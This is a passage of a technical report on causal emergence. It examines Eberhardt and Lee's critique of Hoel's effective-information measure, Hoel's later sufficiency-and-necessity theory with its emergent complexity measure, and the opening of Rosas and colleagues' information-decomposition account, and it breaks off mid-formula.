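Aaronson's objection does not address the grouping itself. In *Causal Emergence*, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee asked whether anybody studying causes would want the groups that maximise EI. They see no problem when all the members of a group have the same effects, but merging states whose effects differ can also maximise EI.

They used numerical search to look for the most extreme cases among systems with three states, because they knew of no exact solution even for systems that small. In one of their matrices, one state leads to a particular next state with probability 0.7 and to the other two with small, roughly equal probabilities. Another state is about equally likely to lead to either of two states and has a small chance of leading to the third. The differences between the two rows add up to 0.8, on a scale where 2 would mean that the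 states never lead to the same next state. Maximising EI still merges them, because merging gives a slightly higher score.

The following matrix, in which the rows for states 1 and 2 also differ by 0.8, shows how this can happen:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Consider a system in which states 1 and 2 each stay put with probability 0.7 and switch to the other with probability 0.3, while state 3 always stays put. With three separate states, effective information (EI) is 0.997 bits, of which 0.918 come from telling state 3 apart from the others and 0.079 from telling states 1 and 2 apart. Merging states 1 and 2 loses the 0.079 bits but raises the intervention frequency of state 3 from a third to a half, which adds 0.082 bits and brings EI to 1 bit. If the probabilities were 0.71 and 0.29 instead,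 the separate states would have the higher EI, at 1.006 bits. Whether states 1 and 2 count as the same state therefore depends on a difference of a few thousandths of a bit, which itself depends on the size of the rest of the system.

Eberhardt and Lee connect this to a problem that the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call ambiguous manipulation. Their example is the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density lipids (HDL and LDL). If these have opposite effects on the heart, then raising total cholesterol by a certain amount has no definite effect, because the result depends on how much of the increase is HDL and how much is LDL.

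Hoel's averaging rule gives every such intervention a definite result by fixing the mixture in advance, as if every change in total cholesterol were half HDL and half LDL. Eberhardt and Lee find the rule arbitrary. When someone sets a thermostat, the air ends up in one particular arrangement, perhaps the one closest to how it was before, not an average over all arrangements with the right temperature. Some of those arrangements are very uneven and would have effects nobody associates with a warm room. If one microstate in a group leaves a caged animal alive and another kills it, the averaged intervention leaves the animal halfway between alive and dead, which neither microstate does.

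*A Law of Emergence* (2025), a preprint that proposes a measure of causal power based on the same kind of intervention, defends the even mixture. Of all the ways to put a system into a given macrostate, the even mixture has the highest entropy, so it sets the macrostate without adding any further pattern at the micro level. The preprint describes this as the equivalent of "doing the least". This is a good reason to prefer the even mixture to an arbitrary one, but we can't use it to predict what will happen when somebody actually turns the thermostat, and what counts as even still depends on how one lists the microstates.

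The cholesterol example has a weakness as an argument against EI specifically. A referee of *Causal Emergence* pointed out that if HDL and LDL cancel out, merging them ought to lower the causal score, so a search for the highest EI should keep them apart. The example illustrates an ambiguous variable, but the evidence that maximising EI sometimes produces one comes from the three-state matrices.

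Another of the paper's referees explained why this kind of averaging does more harm than others. Averaging over patients who respond differently to a drug is normal, but causal models assume that a variable's effect does not depend on how someone sets it. An ambiguous variable such as total cholesterol breaks this assumption, because its effect on the patient's heart depends on how the experimenter raised it. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, that aggregating two quantities with no hidden common cause can make them look as if they had one.

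### Grouping first or waiting first

A macro description should also give consistent answers over time. Suppose that an investigator wants to know how a system behaves over two steps. One way is to find the best grouping for a single step and then run the macro matrix twice. Another is to run the micro matrix twice and then find the best grouping. Eberhardt and Lee require the two routes to lead to the same place, and they show that with EI they usually do not. In their three-state example, grouping first merges two of the states, while running the system first leaves all three separate. The next matrix behaves in the same way:

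$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0.2&0.8\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad T^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0.84&0.16\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

In one step, state 1 always leads to state 3, state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.8, and state 3 always leads to state 2. EI is 0.73 bits for the three states and 0.76 bits with states 1 and 2 grouped, so Hoel's rule merges them. Over two steps, EI is 0.45 bits for the three states and 0.43 bits for the same grouping, and no other grouping exceeds the three-state value. The rule therefore keeps the states separate when applied to the two-step matrix.

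The merged description also makes wrong predictions. In the macro matrix, the group {1, 2} leads to state 3 with probability 0.9, the average of 1 for state 1 and 0.8 for state 2. This average assumes that a system entering the group is equally likely to be in either state, but state 3 always leads to state 2. The macro matrix therefore gives a probability of 0.9 that a system in state 3 will be back there after two steps, while the true probability is 0.8.

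This error can't occur if all the microstates in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group, as they do in the two-neuron system and both eight-state systems. Even then, the best grouping can change with the time step. In the earlier matrix with 0.71 and 0.29, the three separate states score highest over one step, but over two steps they score 0.93 bits and the merged description scores 1 bit.

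Eberhardt and Lee call a description that depends in this way on when the investigator looks "bespoke" for one start and one end point. They worry that it would support the view that the causes named in economics and psychology lack objectivity. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) explains that Hoel's procedure maximizes EI without penalizing mismatch between macro and micro dynamics. Later methods maximize EI only among macro descriptions that still predict the microstates to a required accuracy. This limits how misleading the winning description can be, though someone has to choose the required accuracy.

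### Ties, and emergence that never happens

Several groupings of a system's states may reach its highest EI. For example, suppose a system has five states, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ always lead to $a$, while $d$ and $e$ always lead to $d$. The five separate states score 0.97 bits. Grouping them as {a, b, c} and {d, e} scores 1 bit, the most that any description of this system can reach. Grouping only $a$ with $b$, or only $a$ with $c$, and leaving the other states separate also scores 1 bit. Neither of these last two groupings is a finer version of the other.

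One could break this tie by taking the coarsest grouping. Eberhardt and Lee suspect that worse ties exist, in which a system has one best description with two states and another with three, and neither is a coarser version of the other. They did not construct an example. They also point out that near-ties would be almost as awkward, because a tiny change in the transition probabilities would replace the best description with a quite different one.

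They also distinguish potential from actual emergence. The EI of a macro description is what the system would transmit if something set its macrostates equally often, and whether anything does so is an empirical question. The system may use less than its causal capacity, just as an inexperienced sender may fall far short of a channel's capacity. If the eight-state system spends nearly all its time in states 1 to 7, its 1 bit of causal capacity goes largely unused.

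Hoel anticipated part of this in his 2017 paper, where he suggested that nature may drive some systems with inputs that match a macroscale. This would need checking case by case. One referee of *Causal Emergence* saw nothing wrong with ignoring a system's actual activity if the question is about the mechanism itself, but thought that researchers who care about what a system does should use other measures, such as the one by Rosas and colleagues.

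Checking real systems is difficult. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Hoel's calculation requires both the micro dynamics and a grouping, and that investigators who can only observe a system usually have neither. It may also be impossible to set all of a system's states equally often. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), which builds on EI, lists physical constraints, conservation laws and shared drivers as part of what makes real variables depend on one another. For example, two quantities with a fixed sum cannot take every combination of values.

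### Grouping states by their effects

Eberhardt and Lee prefer to group states by their effects. They start from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should be described as coarsely as possible without losing information about the effect. A goalkeeper facing a penalty needs to know whether the ball will go left or right, and a coarse description of the kick is enough for that. Predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line takes a finer description, because small differences in the kick matter.

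A referee doubted the connection to ambiguity because a cause may fail Yablo's test by being too detailed, and a detailed cause isn't ambiguous. But the definition excludes descriptions that are too coarse, because a finer one would add something, as well as those that are too fine, because they are not the coarsest available.

This idea has a practical counterpart in Causal Feature Learning, a family of algorithms that build macro variables out of detailed measurements. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extended these algorithms to cases where the macro-level effect isn't specified in advance. They group two microstates of the cause if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every effect, and two microstates of the effect if they are as likely as each other under every setting of the cause. In practice the algorithms also group microstates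 whose probabilities differ slightly.

On the noisy eight-state system, these rules give "low" and "high", the same groups that maximise EI. On the degenerate system, they give "low" and "high" as causes but three groups of effects: state 1, state 8, and the six states that never occur as outcomes. EI uses one grouping for both the present and the next state, which Eberhardt and Lee regard as a mistake because a cause may need a finer or coarser description than its effect. In the matrix with 0.7 and 0.3, the rules keep states 1 and 2 apart if the exact next state matters, but merge them if all that matters is whether state 3 comes next, because the two then have the same effect.

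Chalupka's doctoral thesis reports tests of the method on real data. In climate measurements, the algorithms found a causal mechanism that scientists already knew. In a vision experiment, the algorithms learned to change what people saw in an image while altering the image as little as possible.

The reason to group states with identical effects is that doing so loses no information about the chosen effect, although such groups can also score a higher EI than the detailed description, as "low" and "high" do in the noisy system. In terms of the earlier identity, the aim is to find groups in which the present microstate adds nothing once the present macrostate is known. For a perfectly unambiguous grouping, this holds under every distribution of interventions, so Aaronson's objection doesn't arise. Such groups may be rare, however. In Hoel's variant with seven different rows, an investigator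 interested in the exact next state could not merge any states without tolerating some differences, and the investigator would again have to choose how much difference to tolerate.

### Causes or explanations?

Even if the mathematics were beyond dispute and a macro description did score higher, it would still be unclear what kind of thing the score measures. Joe Dewhurst takes up this question in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), first asking whether Hoel's causal emergence is really causal.

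Hoel's measure of EI draws on Pearl's work, and Dewhurst reads it as an interventionist view of causation, in which causes are things one can manipulate to change their effects. He compares it with the philosopher James Woodward's account, which he describes as pragmatic, meaning that it explains how scientists use causal claims without trying to settle what causation ultimately is. On this reading, a high EI would show that a macro description supports good causal explanations. People who hope for emergence usually want more, for example that a mental state has powers beyond those of the underlying brain state.

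Dewhurst then supposes, for the sake of argument, that EI does measure causal power. Macrostates supervene on microstates, so nobody can intervene on a macrostate without also intervening on a microstate. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it changes more than its target. Dewhurst argues that if the macro intervention revealed extra causal power, there should be a matching change at the micro level, which has undergone the same intervention. The inequality supports him, since under the frequencies that a macro intervention produces, the micro level always carries at least as many bits as the macro level.

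Dewhurst next asks whether the result is emergent. Ontological emergence would mean that new properties or powers appear at the higher level. Epistemic emergence means that the higher-level description is better for explaining or predicting, given the limits of whoever uses it. He concludes that Hoel has shown only epistemic emergence, because "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system".

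Dewhurst borrows the notion of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as developed by James Ladyman and Don Ross. A pattern is real if it supports predictions, encodes something about the world more efficiently than a full list of details would, and is needed to track some aspect of the world. Whether one encoding is more efficient than another is an objective matter, so a macrostate can be a real pattern without having any causal power of its own.

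Hoel goes further on The Intrinsic Perspective, claiming that his theory ranks the possible causal descriptions of a system and identifies one as the best. In the discussion with Aaronson, he also made a weaker claim for people who think that causes depend on the question one asks. He argued that most questions do not specify a scale, so anyone who analyses causes still has to choose one, and some scales are better than others.

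Aaronson doubts that EI helps to choose a scale. He asked what else he would know about a system if someone told him that its EI was highest at a certain scale. He does not object to using several scales. A dropped rock falls because someone let go of it, because it is heavier than air, because the Earth is nearby and because spacetime is curved, and the best answer for a four-year-old is not the best one for Einstein.

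Eberhardt and Lee think their results cause trouble for Hoel's theory whether it is about the world or about an investigator's model of it. If the theory describes objective causal structure, then some of that structure is an artefact of the averaging. If it describes what an investigator knows, the investigator should be free to replace the uniform distribution with one based on knowledge of the field, and to revise it as evidence comes in. Different investigators would then arrive at different macro descriptions of the same system.

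In the comments under Aaronson's post, Greg Ver Steeg proposed a version of the measure that fits the real-patterns reading. It takes the most information that any choice of input frequencies can transmit at a given level and divides it by $\log_2$ of the number of states at that level. In the eight-state systems, this maximum is 1 bit at both levels. The detailed description uses eight states and scores 1/3, while the grouped one uses two and scores 1. The measure respects the data-processing inequality and still ranks the grouped description higher, because it transmits the same information with fewer states.

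A more efficient description can lose information, though. For example, if two neurons each copy their own value, A perfectly and B nine times out of ten, together they transmit 1.53 bits using four states, an efficiency of 0.77. A description that tracks only A has an efficiency of 1 but loses about half a bit of that information.

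## Hoel's second theory: causal contributions spread over many levels

The 2013 theory assigns all causation to the level with the highest EI and none to the others. This is awkward for a computer, whose circuits, machine code and operating system all seem to matter to how it works. Hoel counts this as one of two flaws in his first theory. The other is that it depends on EI, and therefore on a uniform intervention distribution. His replacement appeared as a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, in March 2025, and in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026. Hoel no longer looks for a single correct level. He compares any one level to a flat slice through a solid object, and tries to work out how much each level adds to the whole.

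### Sufficiency and necessity

The theory starts from two properties of a single transition, in which a cause $c$ leads to an effect $e$. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs when the experimenter sets the system to some state other than $c$:

$$\text{suff}(e,c)=P(e\mid c),\qquad \text{nec}(e,c)=1-P(e\mid \text{not } c).$$

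For the faulty lamp from the section on effective information, "up" has a sufficiency of 0.8 for "on", because the lamp fails to light one time in five. Its necessity is 1, because the lamp never lights without it.

Hoel chose these two quantities because other people's measures of causation kept turning out to contain them. Comolatti and Hoel, in *Consilience in Causation*, rewrote about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology and statistics in terms of sufficiency ($S$) and necessity ($N$) or close relatives of them. Five of them give the following values for the lamp:

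| Measure | Formula | "Up" causing "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Ellery Eells | $S+N-1$ | 0.8 |
| David Lewis, rescaled | $(S+N-1)/S$ | 1 |
| Patricia Cheng | $(S+N-1)/N$ | 0.8 |
| Patrick Suppes | $S-P(e)$ | 0.4 |
| I. J. Good | $\log_2\big(N/(1-S)\big)$ | 2.3 |

Under certain assumptions, three measures that Pearl defined reduce to those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng. Comolatti and Hoel take this repeated rediscovery as a sign that any measure of causation should contain sufficiency and necessity. It is decent evidence that both matter, but it doesn't settle how to combine them, and the table shows that different combinations give different results.

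Determinism and degeneracy are the information-theoretic versions of the same pair. Hoel replaces degeneracy with specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, so that a higher number always indicates a stronger causal relationship. He calls the pair the causal primitives and combines them into a score, CP:

$$CP=\text{determinism}+\text{specificity}-1=\frac{EI}{\log_2 n}.$$

This is the same quantity as effectiveness in the 2013 theory. The new theory drops the size factor $\log_2 n$ and compares the score across many levels. Hoel also calculates a version from sufficiency and necessity, averaged over all transitions, and reports that the two versions respond similarly to noise and to overlapping effects. Below, CP means determinism plus specificity minus 1 unless otherwise stated.

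### One merger at a time

A micro-to-macro path is a sequence of groupings, each coarser than the one before. For four states, a path might first merge 0 with 1, then add 2 to that group, then add 3. The change in CP at each step is that level's causal contribution, and the total gain along the path is the system's degree of causal emergence.

Hoel first discards groupings that misdescribe the system's behaviour. His test, described in the preprint's supplement, starts a random walker from every state and compares its movements under the micro and macro descriptions. He adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences over five steps and rejects the grouping if the total is not zero. This answers one of Eberhardt and Lee's objections by ruling out the three-state merger in the previous section that made wrong predictions over two steps.

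Hoel ends the path at the grouping with the highest CP among those that pass. If several tie, he picks the one that merges least. He then follows the longest path that leads there.

Hoel's first example has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. States 4 to 7 share the same transition probabilities, and merging them produces a macrostate that always leads to itself. The published scores fit a system in which states 4 to 7 move at random among themselves and each of the other four always leads to itself. In that system, CP is 0.67 with all eight states separate (Hoel gives 0.66), 0.76 after merging two of states 4 to 7, 0.87 after merging three and 1 after merging all four. EI also rises, from 2 bits with eight states to 2.32 bits with five, so both theories pick the same five-state description.

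Hoel continues the path beyond that point by merging the states that stay put into the big group, one at a time. Each of these descriptions passes the consistency test, but none increases CP. Hoel takes this to show why measures of closure, discussed later in this report, can identify valid compressions but not causal contributions. CP stays at 1 throughout these steps, even though EI falls from 2.32 bits to 1 as the states disappear, so only the tie-breaking rule ranks the five-state description above the two-state one.

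### Two groups of four

The theories give different results for a system with two groups of four states. From any state, the system moves at random to one of the four states in the same group. Because the groups are the same size, merging each group into a single macrostate leaves EI at 1 bit, by the previous section's formula.

The table follows one path between these two descriptions, merging states in the two groups by turns:

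| Number of states | EI (bits) | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 | |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The system has no causal emergence under the 2013 theory, because EI never exceeds its starting value, but it has a lot under the 2025 theory, because CP rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel presents this as a case of macro causation that his old theory did not detect.

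Dropping the size term accounts for the whole difference. Both levels carry 1 bit, but the maximum that Hoel divides by is 3 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the two groups. The result is very close to Greg Ver Steeg's efficiency measure, with EI in place of the most information that a level can transmit.

One might suspect that the gain comes from asking an easier question, since "which half comes next?" is easier to answer than "which of eight states comes next?". We can test this by coarsening the effect alone and leaving the cause in full detail. The version of CP built from sufficiency and necessity separates the two changes neatly:

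| Cause | Effect | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | Exact next state | 1/4 | 25/28 | 1/7 |
| Exact state | Next group | 1 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Group | Next group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the gain comes from the easier question, and the other half comes from describing the cause more coarsely, because the exact state was not necessary. If the experimenter rules out one state and picks another at random, three of the seven alternatives keep the system in the same group. This is a numerical version of Hoel's thermostat argument.

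For determinism and specificity, however, the easier question accounts for the whole gain. When the next state is described only by its group, each exact present state determines that group with certainty, and the two possible effects are equally common. Determinism and specificity are then both 1 (with $n$ counting the effects), even though the eight causes are still separate.

The gain therefore reflects a real feature of the system, that four states do the same job, but it is hard to see how it reflects extra influence. In *Now published*, a blog post about the new theory, Hoel criticizes rival accounts for defining what makes a macro description a successful compression instead of what it adds. In this example, though, CP itself measures successful compression, which fits Dewhurst's reading of macrostates as real patterns better than Hoel's.

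Hoel's next experiment on the same system shows the problem with dropping the size term more clearly. Over 50 steps he shifts probability from each state's three neighbours to the state itself, until every state always stays where it is. Halfway through, each state stays where it is with probability 5/8. EI is then 1.45 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the two groups, so grouping loses nearly a third of the information, yet CP rises from 0.48 to 1. At the end, CP is 1 at both levels, so the gain is zero, although EI is 3 bits for the eight states and still 1 bit for the two groups.

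Hoel thinks it makes sense that the gain declines steadily, because the macro level contributes less as the microstates become easier to tell apart. He doesn't claim that the macro level replaces the micro one, so the gain can be positive even when detail is lost. He also allows investigators who want a single best level to restore the size term and weigh CP against it, which brings back the first theory and its problems.

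Removing the size term fixes one oddity. In the previous section's three-state system, raising the probability that each of two states stays put from 0.70 to 0.71 changed whether merging them increased EI. Merging them increases CP at any probability below 1. Even if each of the two stays put 99% of the time, CP is 0.97 with three states and 1 with two. The micro level then contributes nearly everything and the merger adds only 0.03, so it matters little that merging increases CP.

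### Does the gain survive other intervention distributions?

Hoel still recommends setting all states at each level equally often, but he claims the new theory doesn't need this. In the published experiment with two groups of four, he uses the frequencies the system settles into by itself, and the macro frequencies follow directly from the micro ones. CP still rises under this condition, which is the one Aaronson wanted.

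The claim is correct, and algebra explains why. If the experimenter uses any distribution at all for the causes, then

$$\text{determinism}+\text{specificity}-1=\frac{I(C;E)}{\log_2 n}.$$

If both levels share a distribution, the data-processing inequality implies that merging states cannot increase the mutual information in the numerator of CP. CP can then rise only if $\log_2 n$ falls proportionally faster than the mutual information. Any gain in CP that survives Aaronson's condition therefore means that the description uses its states more fully, without carrying more information.

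*Consilience in Causation* provides the broader evidence by comparing the measures on a system with 16 microstates in two groups of eight. The system always moves from one group to the other, so at the macro level it alternates between "on" and "off" whatever happens inside the groups. Comolatti and Hoel could therefore vary the noise and the degeneracy of the microstates while keeping the macro description fixed.

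They applied each measure with three intervention distributions. The first was uniform, the second used the system's own long-run frequencies, and the third was local, covering only states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it by one binary digit. They prefer local interventions because a uniform distribution can bring in absurd alternatives. For example, if a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the friend's failure seems to be the cause, but a uniform distribution would also include the possibility that the Queen of England watered it.

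Every measure showed some macro gains in individual transitions, and usually in the average too. The largest gains came with high noise and high degeneracy. The one exception was average EI under the system's own frequencies, which equals mutual information. Comolatti and Hoel discount this exception because mutual information is zero in a loop of copying units that have always held the same value, even though each unit fully controls the next.

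That is a fair objection to using observed data alone, but the test system makes the general result less impressive. Its macro description is deterministic and has no degeneracy by construction, so most of the measures give it their highest possible value, and any noise in the microstates must then appear as a macro advantage. Comolatti and Hoel call EI the most conservative measure in their sample. It is conservative because its size term lets 16 reliable microstates score higher than two reliable macrostates.

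Measures that use probabilities directly have a further bias towards coarse effects. "It will rain tomorrow" is at least as probable as "it will rain between 3 and 4 millimetres tomorrow", whatever the weather is now, so a cause is usually more sufficient for the vaguer effect. The agreement among the measures shows that macro gains don't depend on one formula or one distribution, but they may still depend on comparing a vague effect with a precise one.

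Comolatti and Hoel varied the test by trying groups of unequal size and noisy networks of NAND gates, which output 0 only if all their inputs are 1. Here the macro description changed along with the microstates, and most measures still showed gains under some conditions. But one measure, which counts how many digits of the next state change after a random flip, favoured the macro level under every condition, and a version of Lewis's measure averaged zero in both systems. Comolatti and Hoel conclude that both may be poor measures of causation. Discounting them makes the results look slightly more consistent than they were.

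### Top-heavy systems and emergent complexity

Since each step along a path has its own gain, Hoel can ask whether the gains cluster at one level or spread over many. He divides each gain by the total, so that the shares add up to 1, and takes their entropy. For a path with $L$ steps after the micro level,

$$p_i=\frac{\Delta CP_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Delta CP_j},\qquad EC=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

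This quantity, emergent complexity (EC), is 0 if a single step provides the whole gain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 L$, if all steps contribute equally.

Hoel applies the theory to two systems of eight states. The first resembles the two groups of four, except that the system sometimes crosses between the groups. His figures match a system that crosses one time in seven. CP is 0.14 at the micro level and 0.41 when each group is one macrostate, and the last of the six mergers accounts for 0.18 of that 0.27 gain. The emergent complexity is 1.67 bits, and Hoel calls such a system top-heavy. EI is 0.41 bits at both the micro level and the two-macrostate level, so the first theory again finds no emergence. In the second system, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three. The total gain in CP is only 0.13, but the emergent complexity is 2.56 bits. The maximum for six steps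 is 2.58, so the gains must be nearly equal across the steps.

These numbers are not fully settled. The April 2025 version of *Causal Emergence 2.0* gives 2.07 bits for the second system, though it gives the same 1.67 bits for the first.

The formula also favours the top of the path. Suppose a description carries 1 bit however many states it has. CP is then $1/\log_2 n$, and going from three states to two raises it by 0.37, more than all the steps from eight states to three combined. So a system can look top-heavy just because a logarithm changes fastest when few states remain. Some systems still have gains that cluster near the bottom, so the bias doesn't decide every case.

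This matters because Hoel bases large claims on the shape of the distribution. In the blog post, he proposes that free will requires a relatively top-heavy system, in which a person's psychological states contribute most to behaviour. Testing this would require separating the brain's effect on the shape from the logarithm's.

The order of mergers matters too. In the table for the two groups of four, the mergers alternate between the groups. If we merge one group completely before starting on the other, CP rises to 0.36 after two mergers and falls to 0.31 after the third. This fall is a negative gain, which cannot be a share in a probability distribution. Hoel's rule for choosing a path doesn't rule out this order, because both paths have the same length and end point. Hoel acknowledges that relying on one path is a limitation.

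### Counting every path

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, removed that limitation by considering all groupings at once. They calculate the CP of every grouping and subtract the highest CP among the finer groupings beneath it. Groupings with a positive remainder form what they call the emergent hierarchy.

Their smallest example has five states: a source that the system leaves, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. Of the 52 possible groupings, five make a positive contribution. The largest contribution comes from the grouping that merges the two cycle states and the two sinks and leaves the source alone. In another example, with six states, CP is 0.63 at the micro level, 0.13 for one grouping into three macrostates and 0.84 for another, so the number of macrostates alone is a poor guide to the quality of a description.

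Jansma and Hoel measure complexity in two ways. The first is the entropy of gains along a path, averaged over all paths. The second is how much the gains differ between groupings with the same number of macrostates. They call a system that scores high on both "literally scale-free", since no single level dominates it.

Jansma and Hoel then looked for such systems by growing random networks, in which each node is a state and each link is a possible transition. A parameter, α, controls how strongly new nodes prefer to attach to nodes that already have many links. At α = 1 the process produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. They grew five networks of 40 states at each setting. Gains clustered near the micro level at low α and near the top at high α, shifting between α = 1 and 1.5, and complexity peaked around α = 1. The match between two meanings of "scale-free",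 one about links and the other about causal contributions across levels, is appealing, but five small networks per setting and one family of growth rules don't establish a law.

The paper's title refers to the reverse task of designing a system with a chosen hierarchy. Jansma and Hoel do this with rings of states, in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8. Merging part of a ring makes its transitions less predictable, but merging the whole ring removes its noise. In a system with a ring of three such states and four states that each lead only to themselves, CP is 0.89 for the seven separate states, 0.88 after merging two states of the ring and 1 after merging all three. With systems of this sort, they produced cases in which only one of 877 groupings makes a contribution.

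The new method drops the requirement in Hoel's single-path version that groupings pass the random-walker test. Jansma and Hoel write that checking for consistency made no significant difference, but they don't show the data. Without the test, the method can again assign contributions to macrostates whose effects depend on which microstate the experimenter chooses, the ambiguity that Eberhardt and Lee objected to. The contributions also generally don't add up to the highest attainable CP, so calling them shares of the system's causation is imprecise. Jansma and Hoel suggest that Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, might give shares that add up to it.

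### The cost of the search

The number of ways to group $n$ states is the $n$th Bell number, which grows faster than any exponential. Eight states have 4,140 groupings, and twenty have about $5\times10^{13}$, which would take a computer more than a year and a half to score at a million per second.

Some methods require less computation. The gap between the micro CP and 1 sets an upper limit on the gain without any search, but it doesn't identify the grouping that would achieve it. Hoel also suggests that large systems with enough structure may always have some macro description with a CP close to 1. If so, we would learn little about a large system from the existence of a high-scoring description, and only the path from the micro level to that description would be informative.

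Jansma and Hoel used a greedy algorithm to handle 40 states. It tries every possible merger of two groups, keeps the best and repeats. One path from 40 states down to one takes 10,660 calculations of CP. They followed several branches, three by default, because the merger that looks best at one step can lead away from the best grouping later.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* contains a shortcut that skips groupings. It adapts a method by Jiang Zhang and colleagues that uses the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix preserves differences between starting distributions. Hoel discards the largest value and compares the second largest with the average of all the values left, including the second largest itself. For the two groups of four this gives 6/7, which equals the gain in the sufficiency-and-necessity version of CP. The shortcut finds one contribution for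 the top-heavy system, of 0.61, and three for the more spread-out system, of 0.49, 0.06 and 0.06.

So far the shortcut has matched the full analysis on small systems built to have clear groups. It needs the complete micro transition matrix, as does every other method here. For ten neurons that are either silent or firing, that matrix has more than a million entries, and each additional neuron quadruples that number.

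## Rosas and colleagues: emergence as information no single part carries

Hoel's methods need a complete transition matrix, but Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues start from recordings in *Reconciling emergences*. They assume that an investigator has measured every part of a system over time and chosen a feature of the whole, such as the centre of a flock of birds. They call the feature causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts by itself.

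Unlike Hoel, Rosas and colleagues compare a feature computed from the microstate with the system's parts taken one at a time, which requires a way to divide information among the parts. They don't dispute that the complete microstate always predicts at least as much as any such feature.

### Dividing information between two sources

A staircase light might have a switch at each end and be on whenever the two switches are in different positions. If both positions are random, knowing one of them gives no information about whether the light is on, but knowing both gives the full 1 bit.

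Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, accounts for such cases. It divides what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into redundant information (Red), which either source provides, unique information (Un) for each source, and synergistic information (Syn), which only the two together provide. These amounts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

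$$I(X_1;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.$$

We can calculate the left-hand sides from data, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. For the staircase light, the first two left-hand sides are zero. If no amount can be negative, the redundant and unique amounts are zero and the synergy is 1 bit.

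Most cases are harder. For an AND gate with two random inputs, each input carries 0.31 bits about the output and the two together carry 0.81. The equations then allow any redundancy between 0 and 0.31 bits, with a synergy that is always 0.19 bits larger. Someone has to supply a fourth equation, and the most common choice is the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule:

$$\text{Red}=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

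The AND gate then has 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Under this rule the weaker source never has unique information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe MMI as the standard choice for Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables and an upper bound on redundancy in other cases. MMI must then also give an upper bound on synergy, because the equations fix the difference between redundancy and synergy.

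The decomposition has 4 separate amounts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so Rosas and colleagues avoid calculating it in full wherever they can.

### Emergent features, and where their information goes

Let $X_t$ be the state of all the parts at time $t$, and let $V_t$ be the feature. Rosas and colleagues require the feature to supervene on the parts in a statistical sense, meaning that once someone knows $X_t$, the feature adds nothing about the system at any other time. It may include some noise, but it can't combine measurements from several moments. The feature is causally emergent if

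$$\text{Un}^{(1)}(V_t;X_{t'}\mid X_t)>0,$$

where $t'$ is a later time. The expression on the left is the information about the later state that $V_t$ carries and no single part carries. Replacing the 1 with a larger number $k$ gives a stricter test, which compares the feature with every group of up to $k$ parts.

According to the paper's main theorem, a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future. A feature depends only on the parts, so anything it predicts that no single part predicts must come from the parts in combination. Conversely, if there is synergy, at least one feature captures it, because the complete state itself counts as a feature. The amount of synergy, which Rosas and colleagues call the system's emergence capacity, also limits how much unique information any feature can have.

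The theorem makes emergence less mysterious. A feature can depend entirely on the parts at one moment and still predict something about the next moment that no single part predicts. This doesn't imply that the feature has any power that the parts lack as a group. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is about prediction, not about whether a behaviour can be explained.

Rosas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence according to what the feature predicts. Take a system of $n$ random bits, whose parity is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the parity determines the next value of the first bit, while all the other bits take new random values. The parity, a feature of the whole system, then predicts something about one part, which they call downward causation. Suppose instead that the next state is a random string with the same parity as the present one.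 The parity then predicts its own future, but no single bit helps predict the next state, and no single bit of the next state can be predicted. They call this causal decoupling and describe such a feature as a "statistical ghost".

### Three criteria and two toy systems

Estimating unique information directly takes a great deal of data. Rosas and colleagues offer three scores that need only ordinary mutual information between pairs of variables:

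$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t'})-\sum_j I(X_t^j;V_{t'}),$$

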